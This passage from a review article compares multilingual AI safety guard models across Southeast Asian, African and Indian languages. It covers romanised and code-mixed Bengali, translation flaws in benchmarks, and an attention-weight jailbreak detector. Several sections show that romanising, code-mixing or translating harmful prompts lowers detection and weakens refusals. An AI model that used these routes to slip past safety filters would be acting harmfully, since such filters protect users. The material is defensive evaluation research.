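| Chua and colleagues: single texts | Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 (Singlish) | Chinese 53.1, Malay 52.8, Tamil 46.8 |
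| | Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 (Singlish) | Chinese 54.2, Malay 65.9, Tamil 73.8 |
| | WildGuard | 78.9 (Singlish) | Chinese 68.8, Malay 39.0, Tamil 2.3 |
| | Qwen3Guard-8B | 79.0 (Singlish) | Chinese 82.5, Malay 84.3, Tamil 83.3 |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 81.7 (Singlish) | Chinese 86.6, Malay 81.6, Tamil 76.7 |

How much Qwen3Guard's performance dropped depended heavily on the languages tested. It lost 3.5 points in the Southeast Asian languages, nothing in Singapore's languages, and about a third of its score in the African languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages. Developers who use the guard can infer little from that count about how well it works in any one language.

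### Missed harm or false alarms

Tasawong and colleagues also report F1 and false positive rates at the guards' usual thresholds. Half of their local prompts are harmful, so recall $R$ can be calculated from F1 and the false positive rate $f$, all written as fractions:

$$R = \frac{F_1(1+f)}{2-F_1}$$

OpenAI's moderation service performs worse in Tamil and Burmese than in English only because it misses more harmful prompts. It caught about half of the harmful English prompts about Singapore and Myanmar, but only 2% of the same prompts in Tamil and none in Burmese. It raised no false alarms in either language.

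Llama Guard 4 instead flagged more safe prompts as harmful. Its recall was about 65% in both English and Burmese, but its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 18.6%. In Tamil, its recall fell from 58% to 51%, and its false positive rate rose from zero to 21.0%. This over-flagging probably explains why it scored better in Tamil than in Singlish on RabakBench, where most texts are unsafe and false positives have little effect on the score.

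From English to Burmese, the larger PolyGuard model's recall fell from 90% to 77% and its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 10.0%. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a general model, also raised more false alarms. Its recall was about 90% in both English and Tamil, but its false positive rate rose from 1.0% in English to 11.9% in Tamil.

One reason for these differences is that developers use the same threshold for every language. A guard that scores all Burmese prompts lower than their English versions will miss more harm, and one that scores them higher will raise more false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the similar point that a guard may be able to reason in a language without having been trained to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in it.

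ShieldGemma 9B's recall fell from 52% in English to 9% in Burmese, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell only from 98.4 to 91.7. It still gave most harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones, so a lower threshold for Burmese would recover much of the loss. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work for OpenAI's service, whose area fell from 97.9 to 60.3, where random guessing would give about 50.

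In the African languages, most models missed more violations than in English. CultureGuard missed a smaller share than in English, yet its F1 fell from 86.8 to 67.0, so it must have raised many more false alarms. Its English F1 requires a recall of at least 77%. If its recall in the African languages was no lower, at most 60% of its alarms there were correct. And if half the conversations followed the rules, it wrongly flagged at least half of those.

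Vajjala also found that both Granite Guardian models flagged too many harmless prompts. She ran them in ten languages on her only test set that includes harmless prompts, and the gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was much wider in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. Granite Guardian's relatively good recall may therefore come partly from flagging more prompts in general.

### Training data, script and language family

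The smaller version of PolyGuard gives some of the clearest evidence about what makes a language difficult. Its training data had safety labels in 17 languages, including Thai but none of the other six in the Southeast Asian test. On the local prompts, its F1 was 4 points lower in Thai than in English and 4 to 5 points lower in Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese, so a guard doesn't seem to need safety labels in a language to work in it. But its F1 fell from 94.0 in English to 31.6 in Tagalog, from 85.0 to 30.5 in Tamil, and from 90.4 to 19.8 in Burmese.

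The amount of text that the underlying language model was trained on explains this pattern better than script or language family. Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai have far more text on the web than Tagalog, Tamil or Burmese. Malay has less, but it is so similar to Indonesian that much of what a model learns from Indonesian probably carries over. Script alone can't explain the pattern, because Thai has its own script but lost little, while Tagalog uses Latin letters and lost two thirds of its score. Language family can't explain it either, because Tagalog belongs to the same family as Malay and Indonesian.

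The larger PolyGuard model's F1 dropped much less in all three of the hardest languages. In Tagalog, for instance, it fell from 94.8 to 87.3. A larger underlying model can apparently make up for some of the missing data, though F1 still fell by 23 points in Tamil.

The African results fit the same explanation. Swahili, Zulu, Luganda and Nyanja are all Bantu languages written in Latin letters. When everything was translated, the models that Abdullahi and colleagues examined misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili and 32% in Zulu, which have more data, but 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The last two figures are rough because the test has only 74 conversations in Luganda and 39 in Nyanja. Ewe, which isn't a Bantu language, was also difficult. With English rules, the error rate was 41% in Ewe and 19% in Swahili.

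WildGuard showed the same pattern on RabakBench, where it did far better in Chinese than in Malay, even though Malay uses Latin letters like English and Chinese doesn't. Amazon's filter had the opposite result, with an F1 of 66.5 in Singlish, 18.5 in Malay, and 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil. Chinese has plenty of training data, so something else must explain the filter's near-total failure there. Amazon may not have set it up to handle Chinese.

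None of these comparisons varied only the amount of training data, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from a lack of it. Guards trained on the languages in question do lose very little, at least in their own developers' tests. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.891 for English prompts and an average of 0.879 for ten Indian languages. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports scores for answers rather than prompts. Its guard trained for Southeast Asia scored 79.6 in English and 77.0 in Burmese, while Google's Model Armor filter fell from 47.8 in English to 29.2 in Burmese.

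## Does it matter how the language is written?

Most multilingual safety tests use each language's standard script, but many people type in Latin letters instead. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled WhatsApp messages that mothers and carers sent to a health charity in India. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 (82%) used Latin letters, as did 73% of the Telugu messages and 39% of the Marathi ones.

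*The Invisible Gap* (2026) notes that people who type their language in Roman letters keep its vocabulary and grammar. For example, "Aap kaise hain" is Hindi for "how are you?" Many also mix in English words, which makes the text code-mixed, or misspell words in either script. If developers use only clean native-script prompts, their guard model may be trained without any labelled examples of these forms.

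### How the form changes the tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed list of pieces that its developers derived from sample text. If the sample contained little Bengali, the list has few Bengali words, and the tokenizer breaks Bengali script into single letters or even parts of letters. It splits romanised Bengali into pieces that mostly come from English and other languages written in Latin letters. A misspelling can make the tokenizer split a word it would otherwise recognise into several pieces that mean little together.

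*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured how many tokens different tokenizers need. With the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a text in Bengali script takes 5.0 times as many tokens as its English version, and romanising it cuts the count by 63%. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali script takes only 1.7 times as many tokens as English, and romanising makes almost no difference. With the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, romanising increases the count by 37%.

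Fewer tokens don't necessarily make a text easier for a model to understand. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared models trained on romanised Nepali, and the one whose tokenizer split words the least scored lowest. It probably matters more whether the model has seen the tokens often enough, in the right language, to learn what they mean.

Harmful prompts are harder to detect in romanised text because its spelling varies. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) spells the Bengali word for "how" as "kibhabe", while *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) spells it "kivabe". Latin letters also merge sounds that Bengali script keeps apart, such as long and short vowels.

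### The same Bengali prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bengali prompts from six public datasets and labelled each one Safe, Offensive, Harmful or Severe. A language model then rewrote every prompt in Latin letters, and a program made a code-mixed version by replacing about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. They set aside 2,049 prompts for testing, each with the same label in all three forms. Any difference in a guard's results between forms must therefore come from how the prompts are written.

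The table shows how three existing guards performed, counting Offensive, Harmful and Severe prompts as harmful. The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, so a program that flags everything, or flags at random, would score about zero there.

| Guard | Form | Harmful prompts missed (of 1,351) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 698) | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
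| PolyGuard-Qwen | Native script | 32.7% | 2.3% | 65.0 |
| | Code-mixed | 35.2% | 2.4% | 62.4 |
| | Romanised | 60.4% | 5.6% | 34.0 |
| IndicGuard | Native script | 30.3% | 10.6% | 59.1 |
| | Code-mixed | 32.3% | 9.9% | 57.8 |
| | Romanised | 62.9% | 4.7% | 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Native script | 57.3% | 1.0% | 41.7 |
| | Code-mixed | 60.1% | 1.0% | 38.9 |
| | Romanised | 51.8% | 19.8% | 28.4 |

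Code-mixing made little difference, probably because most of the words stayed in Bengali script. Romanising the text roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard-Qwen and IndicGuard. IndicGuard's training data included Bengali, but Google Translate had produced it in native script.

Romanising the prompts made Llama Guard 3, like the other guards, worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its recall rose from 42.7% in native script to 48.2% because it flagged more prompts of both kinds, about 74 more harmful ones and about 131 more harmless ones.

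IndicGuard flagged fewer prompts, both harmful and harmless, in romanised form than in native script, so lowering its threshold for romanised text might catch some of the harmful prompts it missed. PolyGuard-Qwen missed more harmful prompts in romanised form and also raised more false alarms, so no threshold could restore its native-script performance.

### How far to trust the miss rates

The miss rates in all three forms are probably too high, because Kabir and colleagues labeled whole categories of prompts rather than individual prompts. XSafety, a public multilingual test, supplies 520 of the 1,351 harmful prompts. Every prompt in its mental-health category counts as Harmful, and every prompt in its ethics category counts as Offensive.

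Hassan and Hossain also drew on XSafety, but their examples of prompts a chatbot should answer include questions about talking calmly to a friend who is always negative and about balancing privacy with the public interest. If XSafety's categories contain many questions like these, a guard that correctly passes them will be penalized for missing harmful prompts.

The increase in miss rate from native script to romanised text is more reliable, because any wrong labels are the same in every form. It also appears among Severe prompts, the most serious category, where PolyGuard-Qwen's miss rate rose from 16% to 45% and IndicGuard's from 16% to 52%.

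Nobody checked the romanised and code-mixed prompts by hand, and some are faulty. In one published example, a customer asks how to get help from a seller, but the code-mixed version has the English word "for" where "help" should be. Real users probably mix languages more sensibly, so the test may not show how guards handle natural code-mixing.

Some evidence on romanised text comes from real users. Khullar and colleagues had language models sort the health charity's messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. The models did worse on romanised messages than on native-script ones. For the best models, the average gap was 1 to 8 points of F1. The gap reached 24 points in Nepali.

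The researchers then used GPT-4o to convert the romanised messages back into native script. This raised the F1 of another model, Qwen3-80B, from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the same as its 78.2 on messages originally written in native script. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the romanised writing rather than from differences in what people write about. A guard might benefit from the same conversion, although detecting harm is a different task from sorting health messages.

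Some models can handle romanised Bengali without any conversion. Kabir and colleagues asked six chat models to label the test prompts, and the average miss rate rose from 47.0% in native script to 63.4% in romanised form. The rate for Cohere's Command A+ rose from 49.2% to 87.8%, but the rate for Google's Gemma 4 31B rose only from 47.4% to 49.1%. Romanised text evidently keeps enough information for some models to judge it about as well as native script.

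### A small classifier trained on all three forms

Kabir and colleagues also built a classifier, BanglaShield. They started from MuRIL, a model with 237 million parameters that Google had trained on Indian languages, including pairs of native-script and romanised text. They trained it further on 7,172 of their labelled prompts, each in all three forms, for a total of 21,516 texts.

BanglaShield's macro-F1, here an average over the four labels, was 87.8 in native script, 88.3 in code-mixed text and 84.4 in romanised text. It passed at most 1.0% of harmful prompts as safe in any form. The best chat model scored 43.9 in native script and 41.6 in romanised text, but the comparison is unfair because the chat models were given only the names of the four labels, while BanglaShield was trained on thousands of examples of how the researchers applied them.

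To find out whether the classifier needed all three forms, the researchers also trained versions on one form each. The table shows their macro-F1.

| Training text | Tested on native script | Tested on code-mixed text | Tested on romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

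A version trained on native script transferred fairly well to code-mixed text but hardly at all to romanised text, even though MuRIL's original training had included romanised text. Training on all three forms did not reduce performance on native script. For this classifier, then, including romanised examples in the training data solved the problem.

### Does the classifier recognise harm or the source?

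The high scores may partly reflect how the researchers assembled the data. The safety datasets contained few harmless prompts, so the researchers used fixed templates to turn negative product reviews into customer support requests. These requests make up 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts, and the same templates appear in the training data. Another 691 test prompts come from three datasets that contributed only harmful prompts. So for 1,267 of the 2,049 test prompts, knowing the source is enough to tell whether the label is Safe.

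A program that passed the converted reviews and flagged everything else would catch every harmful prompt and wrongly flag only the 122 harmless prompts that weren't converted reviews. It would be 94% accurate without checking whether any prompt was harmful.

BanglaShield does better than that. Its reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 of those 122 prompts in native script and 23 or 24 in romanised form, so it must have learned something beyond recognising the reviews. But its false positive rates on those 122 prompts are about 14% and 19%, compared with about 2% and 3% over all 698 harmless prompts. The higher rates are probably a better guide to its errors in a chat service, which gets many kinds of harmless request besides product complaints.

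Kabir and colleagues also break down accuracy on the four labels by source:

| Source | Test prompts (harmless) | BanglaShield, native script | BanglaShield, romanised | Chat models' average, native script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 576 (576) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| IndicSafe | 100 (34) | 93.0% | 90.0% | 51.8% |
| XSafety | 520 (0) | 91.7% | 87.9% | 18.2% |
| BanglaSafe | 108 (0) | 84.3% | 86.1% | 9.0% |
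| MultiJail | 63 (0) | 79.4% | 76.2% | 24.1% |
| LinguaSafe | 682 (88) | 78.3% | 72.8% | 36.4% |

The reviews raise all the scores. Without them, BanglaShield's accuracy in native script would fall from 88.9% to about 85%, and the chat models' average from 48.5% to about 28%. The reviews therefore don't explain BanglaShield's lead.

The labelling rules probably explain much of the classifier's lead over the chat models. One of its largest leads is on XSafety, where a classifier can get the right label by recognising the category, whether or not the individual prompt is harmful. BanglaSafe's prompts are based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, and 88 of the 108 are labelled Severe, a label the chat models rarely used. The chat models may have recognised many of these prompts as harmful and still been marked wrong for choosing a milder label, although Kabir and colleagues take the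 result as evidence that chat models miss local harms.

A stronger test would leave one source out of training and then measure the classifier on it, but Kabir and colleagues don't report one. They also trained the classifier only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

### Using a chat model as its own filter

A chat service without a separate guard could have the chat model label each prompt first and refuse those labeled Harmful or Severe. Kabir and colleagues calculated the effect of such a filter. They had already collected the six chat models' answers to the 1,037 Harmful and Severe prompts, and other language models had judged whether each answer complied. The researchers then counted as refused every prompt that the filter would have blocked.

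| Filter | Compliance, native script | Compliance, code-mixed | Compliance, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |
| The chat model's own label | 30.2% | 30.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5% | 27.8% | 19.3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 19.6% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 16.5% | 16.6% | 22.6% |

Filtering prompts by the models' own labels reduced compliance by only five or six points, even though the models labelled about 60% of Severe prompts in native script as Harmful or Severe. The reduction was small because a model is more likely to comply with a prompt when it doesn't recognise the harm, and its own labels miss those prompts. A separate guard can catch some of them because it makes different mistakes.

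Without a filter, average compliance with harmful prompts was slightly lower in romanised form than in native script, but mainly because two models, Command A+ and the Bengali model TigerLLM, often seemed not to understand the romanised prompts. GPT-4.1 mini, which did understand them, complied with 53% of the harmful prompts in romanised form and 44% in native script. Compliance with romanised prompts was lowest when Llama Guard 3 was the filter, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless romanised prompts.

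In native script, PolyGuard-Qwen and IndicGuard also blocked more than 60% of the Offensive prompts, even though the researchers define these as prompts that deserve a useful answer. The compliance figures are rough, because the two judge models agreed only 48% of the time on whether an answer complied. A third model settled the disagreements.

### Misspelling, dialect and other languages

Hassan and Hossain tested more forms of Bengali but with far fewer prompts. The six forms were standard Bengali, romanised Bengali, romanised Bengali with English nouns, Bengali script with English nouns, misspelt Bengali, and regional dialect. Their guard, BanglaVeilGuard, is much simpler than a language model. It counts words and short sequences of letters, then uses a linear classifier to estimate the risk. Counting short sequences helps with irregular spelling, since "kibhabe" and "kivabe" both contain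 "abe". The guard also adds a cleaned-up version of the prompt and Bengali equivalents of common romanised words.

BanglaVeilGuard caught 88.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 20.0% of harmless ones. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 55.2% and flagged 13.3%, while NVIDIA's Nemotron guard caught 41.7% and flagged 35.6%. BanglaVeilGuard had the advantage of training on prompts from the same sources and in the same six forms as the test prompts. It also receives a tag identifying each prompt's form, which a live service would have to work out. The size of the test is unclear. Hassan and Hossain report 354 prompts, 204 of them harmful, but no whole number of prompts out of 204 gives 88.5%. All three guards' percentages fit a smaller test with 96 harmful and 90 harmless prompts.

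The guard blocked harmless prompts most often when they were in dialect. Hassan and Hossain put it in front of a small version of TigerLLM that almost never refused anything by itself. Together they refused 8 of 30 harmless romanised prompts, 10 of 30 in standard Bengali, 13 of 30 misspelt ones and 17 of 28 in dialect. They let through the same share of harmful prompts, 7.3%, in romanised and standard Bengali, which fits Kabir and colleagues' finding that training on romanised text removes most of the gap. The dialect prompts came from a separate collection of hate speech, so their content may have caused some of the extra refusals.

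Beyond Bengali, *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested how three chat models respond to harmful requests in 18 languages. Romanising the text generally weakened refusals in well-resourced languages that normally use a non-Latin script, but changing the spelling or script had little effect in most languages that already use Latin letters. Mixing languages weakened refusals more evenly across well-resourced and low-resource languages.

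Mixing had a larger effect in *Minionese* than in Kabir and colleagues' test, possibly because Ifebi and colleagues chose which words to replace, rather than replacing words at random as Kabir and colleagues did. But *Minionese* measures refusals by chat models, not detection by guards, and it counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the model misunderstood the question. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that romanising stops a model from recognising the harm, but they haven't tested this explanation, because they examined the models' internal numbers only for ordinary translations.

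## Is the measured loss caused by the language or by the test?

If a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts in English and 70% in Bengali, it may be worse at Bengali, but translation may also have changed the prompts. Many multilingual tests consist largely of prompts translated from English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that a prompt about hot-wiring a car had been translated into one about warming a car. A guard is right to allow the translated prompt, but a test that keeps the English prompt's "harmful" label counts this as a miss.

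A good translation can also lower the score. The harm may depend on local knowledge that the guard lacks, such as what an insult means in a particular country. Or the English label may no longer fit, because a request that sounds threatening in English may sound ordinary to speakers of the other language.

Much of the evidence that separates these explanations comes from chat models, so it is indirect evidence about detectors, which only have to recognise harm. A chat model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

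### Separating the language from the prompt

Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers to the 315 prompts from Deng and colleagues, in English and nine other languages. The answers came from 16 chat models from five companies. Most of the models were run at several levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. GPT-5.2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the chat models are the pupils, and a safe answer counts as correct. For model $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$, the chance of a safe answer is

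$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. Four of the quantities matter most:

- $\theta_j$ is the model's robustness, or how reliably it answers safely.
- $\beta_i$ is the prompt's hardness in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the language's difficulty, which applies to every prompt.
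- $\tau_{iL}$ is the prompt-specific language gap, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.

The term $\delta_{jL}$ allows a model to be unusually strong or weak in one language, and $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply a prompt separates robust models from weak ones. In a simple example, $\delta$ is 0, $\alpha$ is 1, the model's robustness is 2, the prompt's hardness is 0.5 and the language's difficulty is 0.3.

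| Case | Robustness minus difficulty | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Other language, no prompt-specific gap | 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | 77% |
| Other language, gap of 1.2 | 2 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 1.2 = 0 | 50% |

A plain average over prompts would mix the small loss on every prompt with the large loss on a few. Mistranslations and cultural mismatches are most likely to show up among the large losses.

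The data alone can't separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$, though. Adding 1 to a language's difficulty and subtracting 1 from all its prompt gaps gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that most gaps are close to zero, and used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages as fixed points.

They tested that choice on simulated data. When half the prompts were harder in the other languages by the same amount, 60% of the chosen prompts were among the harder ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking at random. With a mixture of gaps like the one in their real data, 27% were. So if translation made a large share of prompts harder, the method would probably attribute part of that added difficulty to the language.

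### Models that do worse in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model was more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The other configurations with this pattern came from DeepSeek and Claude. If each chat model is counted once, six of 16 show the pattern, and four of those six are versions of Grok, so the finding is less broad than it appears from the count of configurations.

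Misunderstood prompts, which a model may answer harmlessly by accident, explain little of the difference between English and the low-resource languages. Only 2.2% of the Grok answers looked like failures to understand, and after correcting for them, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse.

The pattern also appeared on XSafety, which uses machine translation. There, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but the set of configurations was partly different, with eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT. Whether a particular model does worst in English therefore seems to depend partly on the prompts. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), which covers five European languages, had already found such a case. Llama 3.1 was safe 98.7% of the time overall, but only 55% on English prompts in one propaganda category.

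Zhang and colleagues can't explain the reversal, but it means that an English score isn't an upper limit for other languages, at least for chat models. Nobody has run the same analysis on guards, where it would also need harmless prompts.

### What native speakers found

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali, one per language, rated the translations of all 315 prompts. They rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and another 66 as having notable problems. Together these make up 11% of the translations, even though Deng and colleagues had used native speakers as translators.

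The average language gap was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones. In the example above, this would be the difference between a 65% and a 75% chance of a safe answer. Among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance.

Part of that link may come from the scoring. GPT-5.2's scale ran from a clear refusal to step-by-step help with harm, and had no level for a helpful answer to a harmless question. A model that correctly explained how to warm a car may therefore have received an unsafe score.

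Across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gap. But only 4% of the rated translations were poor, and a rare problem can't explain much of the overall variation, even if it badly distorts individual prompts. No one rated the translations into Swahili and Javanese, which had the largest shares of prompts with a substantial gap (34% and 44%, compared with 17% to 27% elsewhere). For these two languages, the evidence on translation quality comes from automatic measures, which are probably less reliable in languages with little data.

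The native speakers also looked at 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme gaps. In 12, they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to American social security numbers. Five of those 12 requests had lost some of their force, for example by sounding less threatening or less specific. Zhang and colleagues call such mismatches a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the gaps, because the sample is small. Confirming it would also require checking prompts without a gap, since mismatches might be just as common there.

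Some of the English labels were doubtful before anyone translated the prompts. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

### How much of a guard's loss translation could explain

If a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts in each of two languages, it can still score lower in the second because of translation errors. For example, 11% of the translated prompts might no longer be harmful but still be labelled as harmful in the test. If the guard correctly passes those, its measured recall in the second language would be 0.89 × 0.90, or about 80%, which is ten points lower even though it handles both languages equally well.

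Errors on that scale could account for the few points that many guards lose in Indonesian or Vietnamese. They are too small to explain WildGuard's near-total failure in Tamil, or why OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the harmful Burmese prompts that native speakers had written, so those losses must come mostly from the detectors.

### Does local wording make a test harder?

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on machine-translated prompts. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts, but to 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The note treats this rate as a lower bound because Abdullahi and colleagues found that guards did much worse on localised African prompts. But those localised prompts had also gone through Google Translate.

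*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares English prompts with translated and culturally localised ones across 59 languages. Localising the prompts reduced unsafe answers for five of seven leading chat models on one set of prompts and six of seven on another, but increased them for two other models. The reductions may occur because natural wording makes a harmful request easier to recognise. If so, clumsy translation causes part of the measured loss.

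Machine-translated test items can lower scores on harmless tasks too. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) tested how well models follow instructions. In Yoruba, the models averaged 22.1% on localised items and 19.8% on machine-translated ones, while the differences in Arabic and Chinese were minimal.

However, local wording is different from local knowledge. Tasawong and colleagues found that guards did badly on content that breaks local taboos in English as well, so better translation wouldn't help with that.

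### A test in 79 languages

Welo Data, which supplies AI training data and sells evaluations, tested ten chat models in 79 languages. Its *Global Security Blind Spots* concludes that translation alone often gets past a model's safety training. The October 2026 analysis counts only prompts that a model had answered safely in English. On these prompts, the mean rates of unsafe answers in other languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

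Counting only prompts that got a safe answer in English keeps out those a model would answer in any language, but it also guarantees that English looks best, even for a model that does worse in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers at random 20% of the time in every language. If researchers ask each prompt once per language and keep those with a safe English answer, the measured unsafe rate is zero in English and 20% everywhere else, although the language made no difference. Chat models' answers do vary between attempts, and Zhang and colleagues found more variation in low-resource languages.

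The rates are also confounded by translations too broken to convey the request properly. A high rate in one language may therefore reflect the translation system as well as the chat models. The ranking of the ten models was unstable, so the study is weak evidence of which is safest.

Welo Data selected the test items for its public leaderboard even more heavily, choosing 50 prompts to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages and favouring the languages with the largest gaps. This selection partly explains why every model on the leaderboard was less safe outside English. The rate of unsafe answers in English is also imprecise when based on only 50 prompts. If five answers were unsafe, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

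For the leaderboard, the company translates each answer back into English before a model judges it, and the translation can change the verdict. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared harm labels for the same answers with and without translation. The labels agreed for only 72.4% of the 163 answers in its Igbo sample. Tests of input-side detectors avoid this problem because there is no answer to judge.

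### What existing tests leave out

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 test sets, 27 of them about safety. Only eight of the 37 consist entirely of text by native authors, while 25 mix native, translated and machine-written text. Low-resource languages are the main focus of seven of the 27 safety tests, compared with nine of the ten tests of general ability.

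Machine translation can produce a much higher error rate than the 11% that native speakers found in Deng and colleagues' prompts. LinguaSafe, one of the tests in the review, started with an error rate of 71% in Bengali and reduced it to 12% by having language models and people refine the text. Many of those errors may have left the harmful meaning intact. But ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe text for another test and sometimes altered the content.

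A machine-translated test can also make a guard look better than it is. PolyGuard's training data was 77% machine-translated from English, so a test made the same way resembles that data more closely than real users' prompts do.

The quality of the labels matters too. In a shared competition to detect hate speech, the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English. The annotators agreed with each other much more often on the Bodo texts, which were also easier on average.

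Only five of the 27 safety tests systematically measure false alarms. In one of those five, a filter that flags statistically unusual wording blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali prompts.

The review's scores are approximate. When the second author rescored 12 of the test sets, the two authors gave the same score only 51% of the time. They agreed little more than chance would predict on how much a test relies on native text.

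### Checks for a test of a detector

To find out whether a detector handles a language badly, a test needs to rule out the other explanations:

- **Labels for the text as written.** Native speakers should label every prompt in their own language without seeing the English label or the detector's verdict. Relabelling only the detector's apparent errors, as HaloGuard's developers did, favours the detector. The native speakers in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) checked translations for retained harmful intent as well as fluency, but only on a small sample.
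- **A translation control.** Researchers can translate the English prompts into the other language and back, then run the detector on the result. If its recall drops even on this English text, translation has probably weakened some requests.
- **Literal and local versions.** *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pairs literal translations with localised prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Running a detector on both would show how much the wording matters. An English version of the localised prompts would separate missing local knowledge from poor handling of the language.
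- **Harmless prompts in every language.** These should match the harmful ones in topic and style, and researchers should compare recall at the same false positive rate. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. Another model's refusals of unsafe prompts stayed largely stable, while its refusals of safe ones rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% elsewhere. A single combined score would hide the difference.
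- **Enough prompts, in English too.** With no unsafe answers to 75 prompts, as in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the true English rate could still be almost 5%, about half the rate measured in the other languages.

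## Can attention weights flag a templated prompt?

A guard model classifies a prompt by its text, so it can miss a template with unfamiliar wording. Some researchers have instead tried to detect templates by their effect on a language model. Most chat services put a system prompt before the user's message. It contains the developer's instructions, which often include a safety rule, such as not to give out harmful information. The hypothesis is that a template works by drawing the model's attention away from these instructions. If so, the shift should appear in the attention weights however the template is worded, and a detector trained on known templates could recognise new ones.

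### How AttentionDefense works

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, built a detector on this idea at Microsoft. It uses a small language model that runs separately from the main one:

1. The small model reads a fixed system prompt followed by the user's prompt.
2. It generates a single token.
3. In the last layer, each attention head has a weight from that token to every token of the system prompt. The detector keeps these weights and discards the weights on the user's prompt.
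4. It normalises the weights within each head.
5. A random forest labels the prompt as a jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model break its rules) or as harmless.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree compares some of its input numbers with cut-offs learned in training and then votes. The forest needs the same number of inputs every time. The system prompt is fixed, so if it has 20 tokens and the layer has 32 heads, there are always 640 inputs, however long the user's prompt is.

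The normalisation affects what the detector can measure. If $a_{hj}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on system-prompt token $j$, the normalised weight is

$$z_{hj} = \frac{a_{hj} - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are a mean and a standard deviation. Siska and Sankaran's formula suggests that they calculate both from the head's weights for one prompt. In that case, a head with weights of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 on three tokens gives exactly the same result as one with weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, namely −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The second head pays half as much attention to the system prompt, but the random forest can't tell. It would only see which parts of the system prompt get more attention than others, which isn't quite the shift in the hypothesis.

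Siska and Sankaran also tested 15 system prompts. They wrote three instructions against harmful content and three against attempts to override instructions, then tried each one alone and every pair across the two groups. The best prompt for Microsoft's Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, was a single sentence about refusing commands to disregard things, with no mention of harm. The detector may therefore react mainly to the template rather than the payload.

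### The scores on known and new jailbreaks

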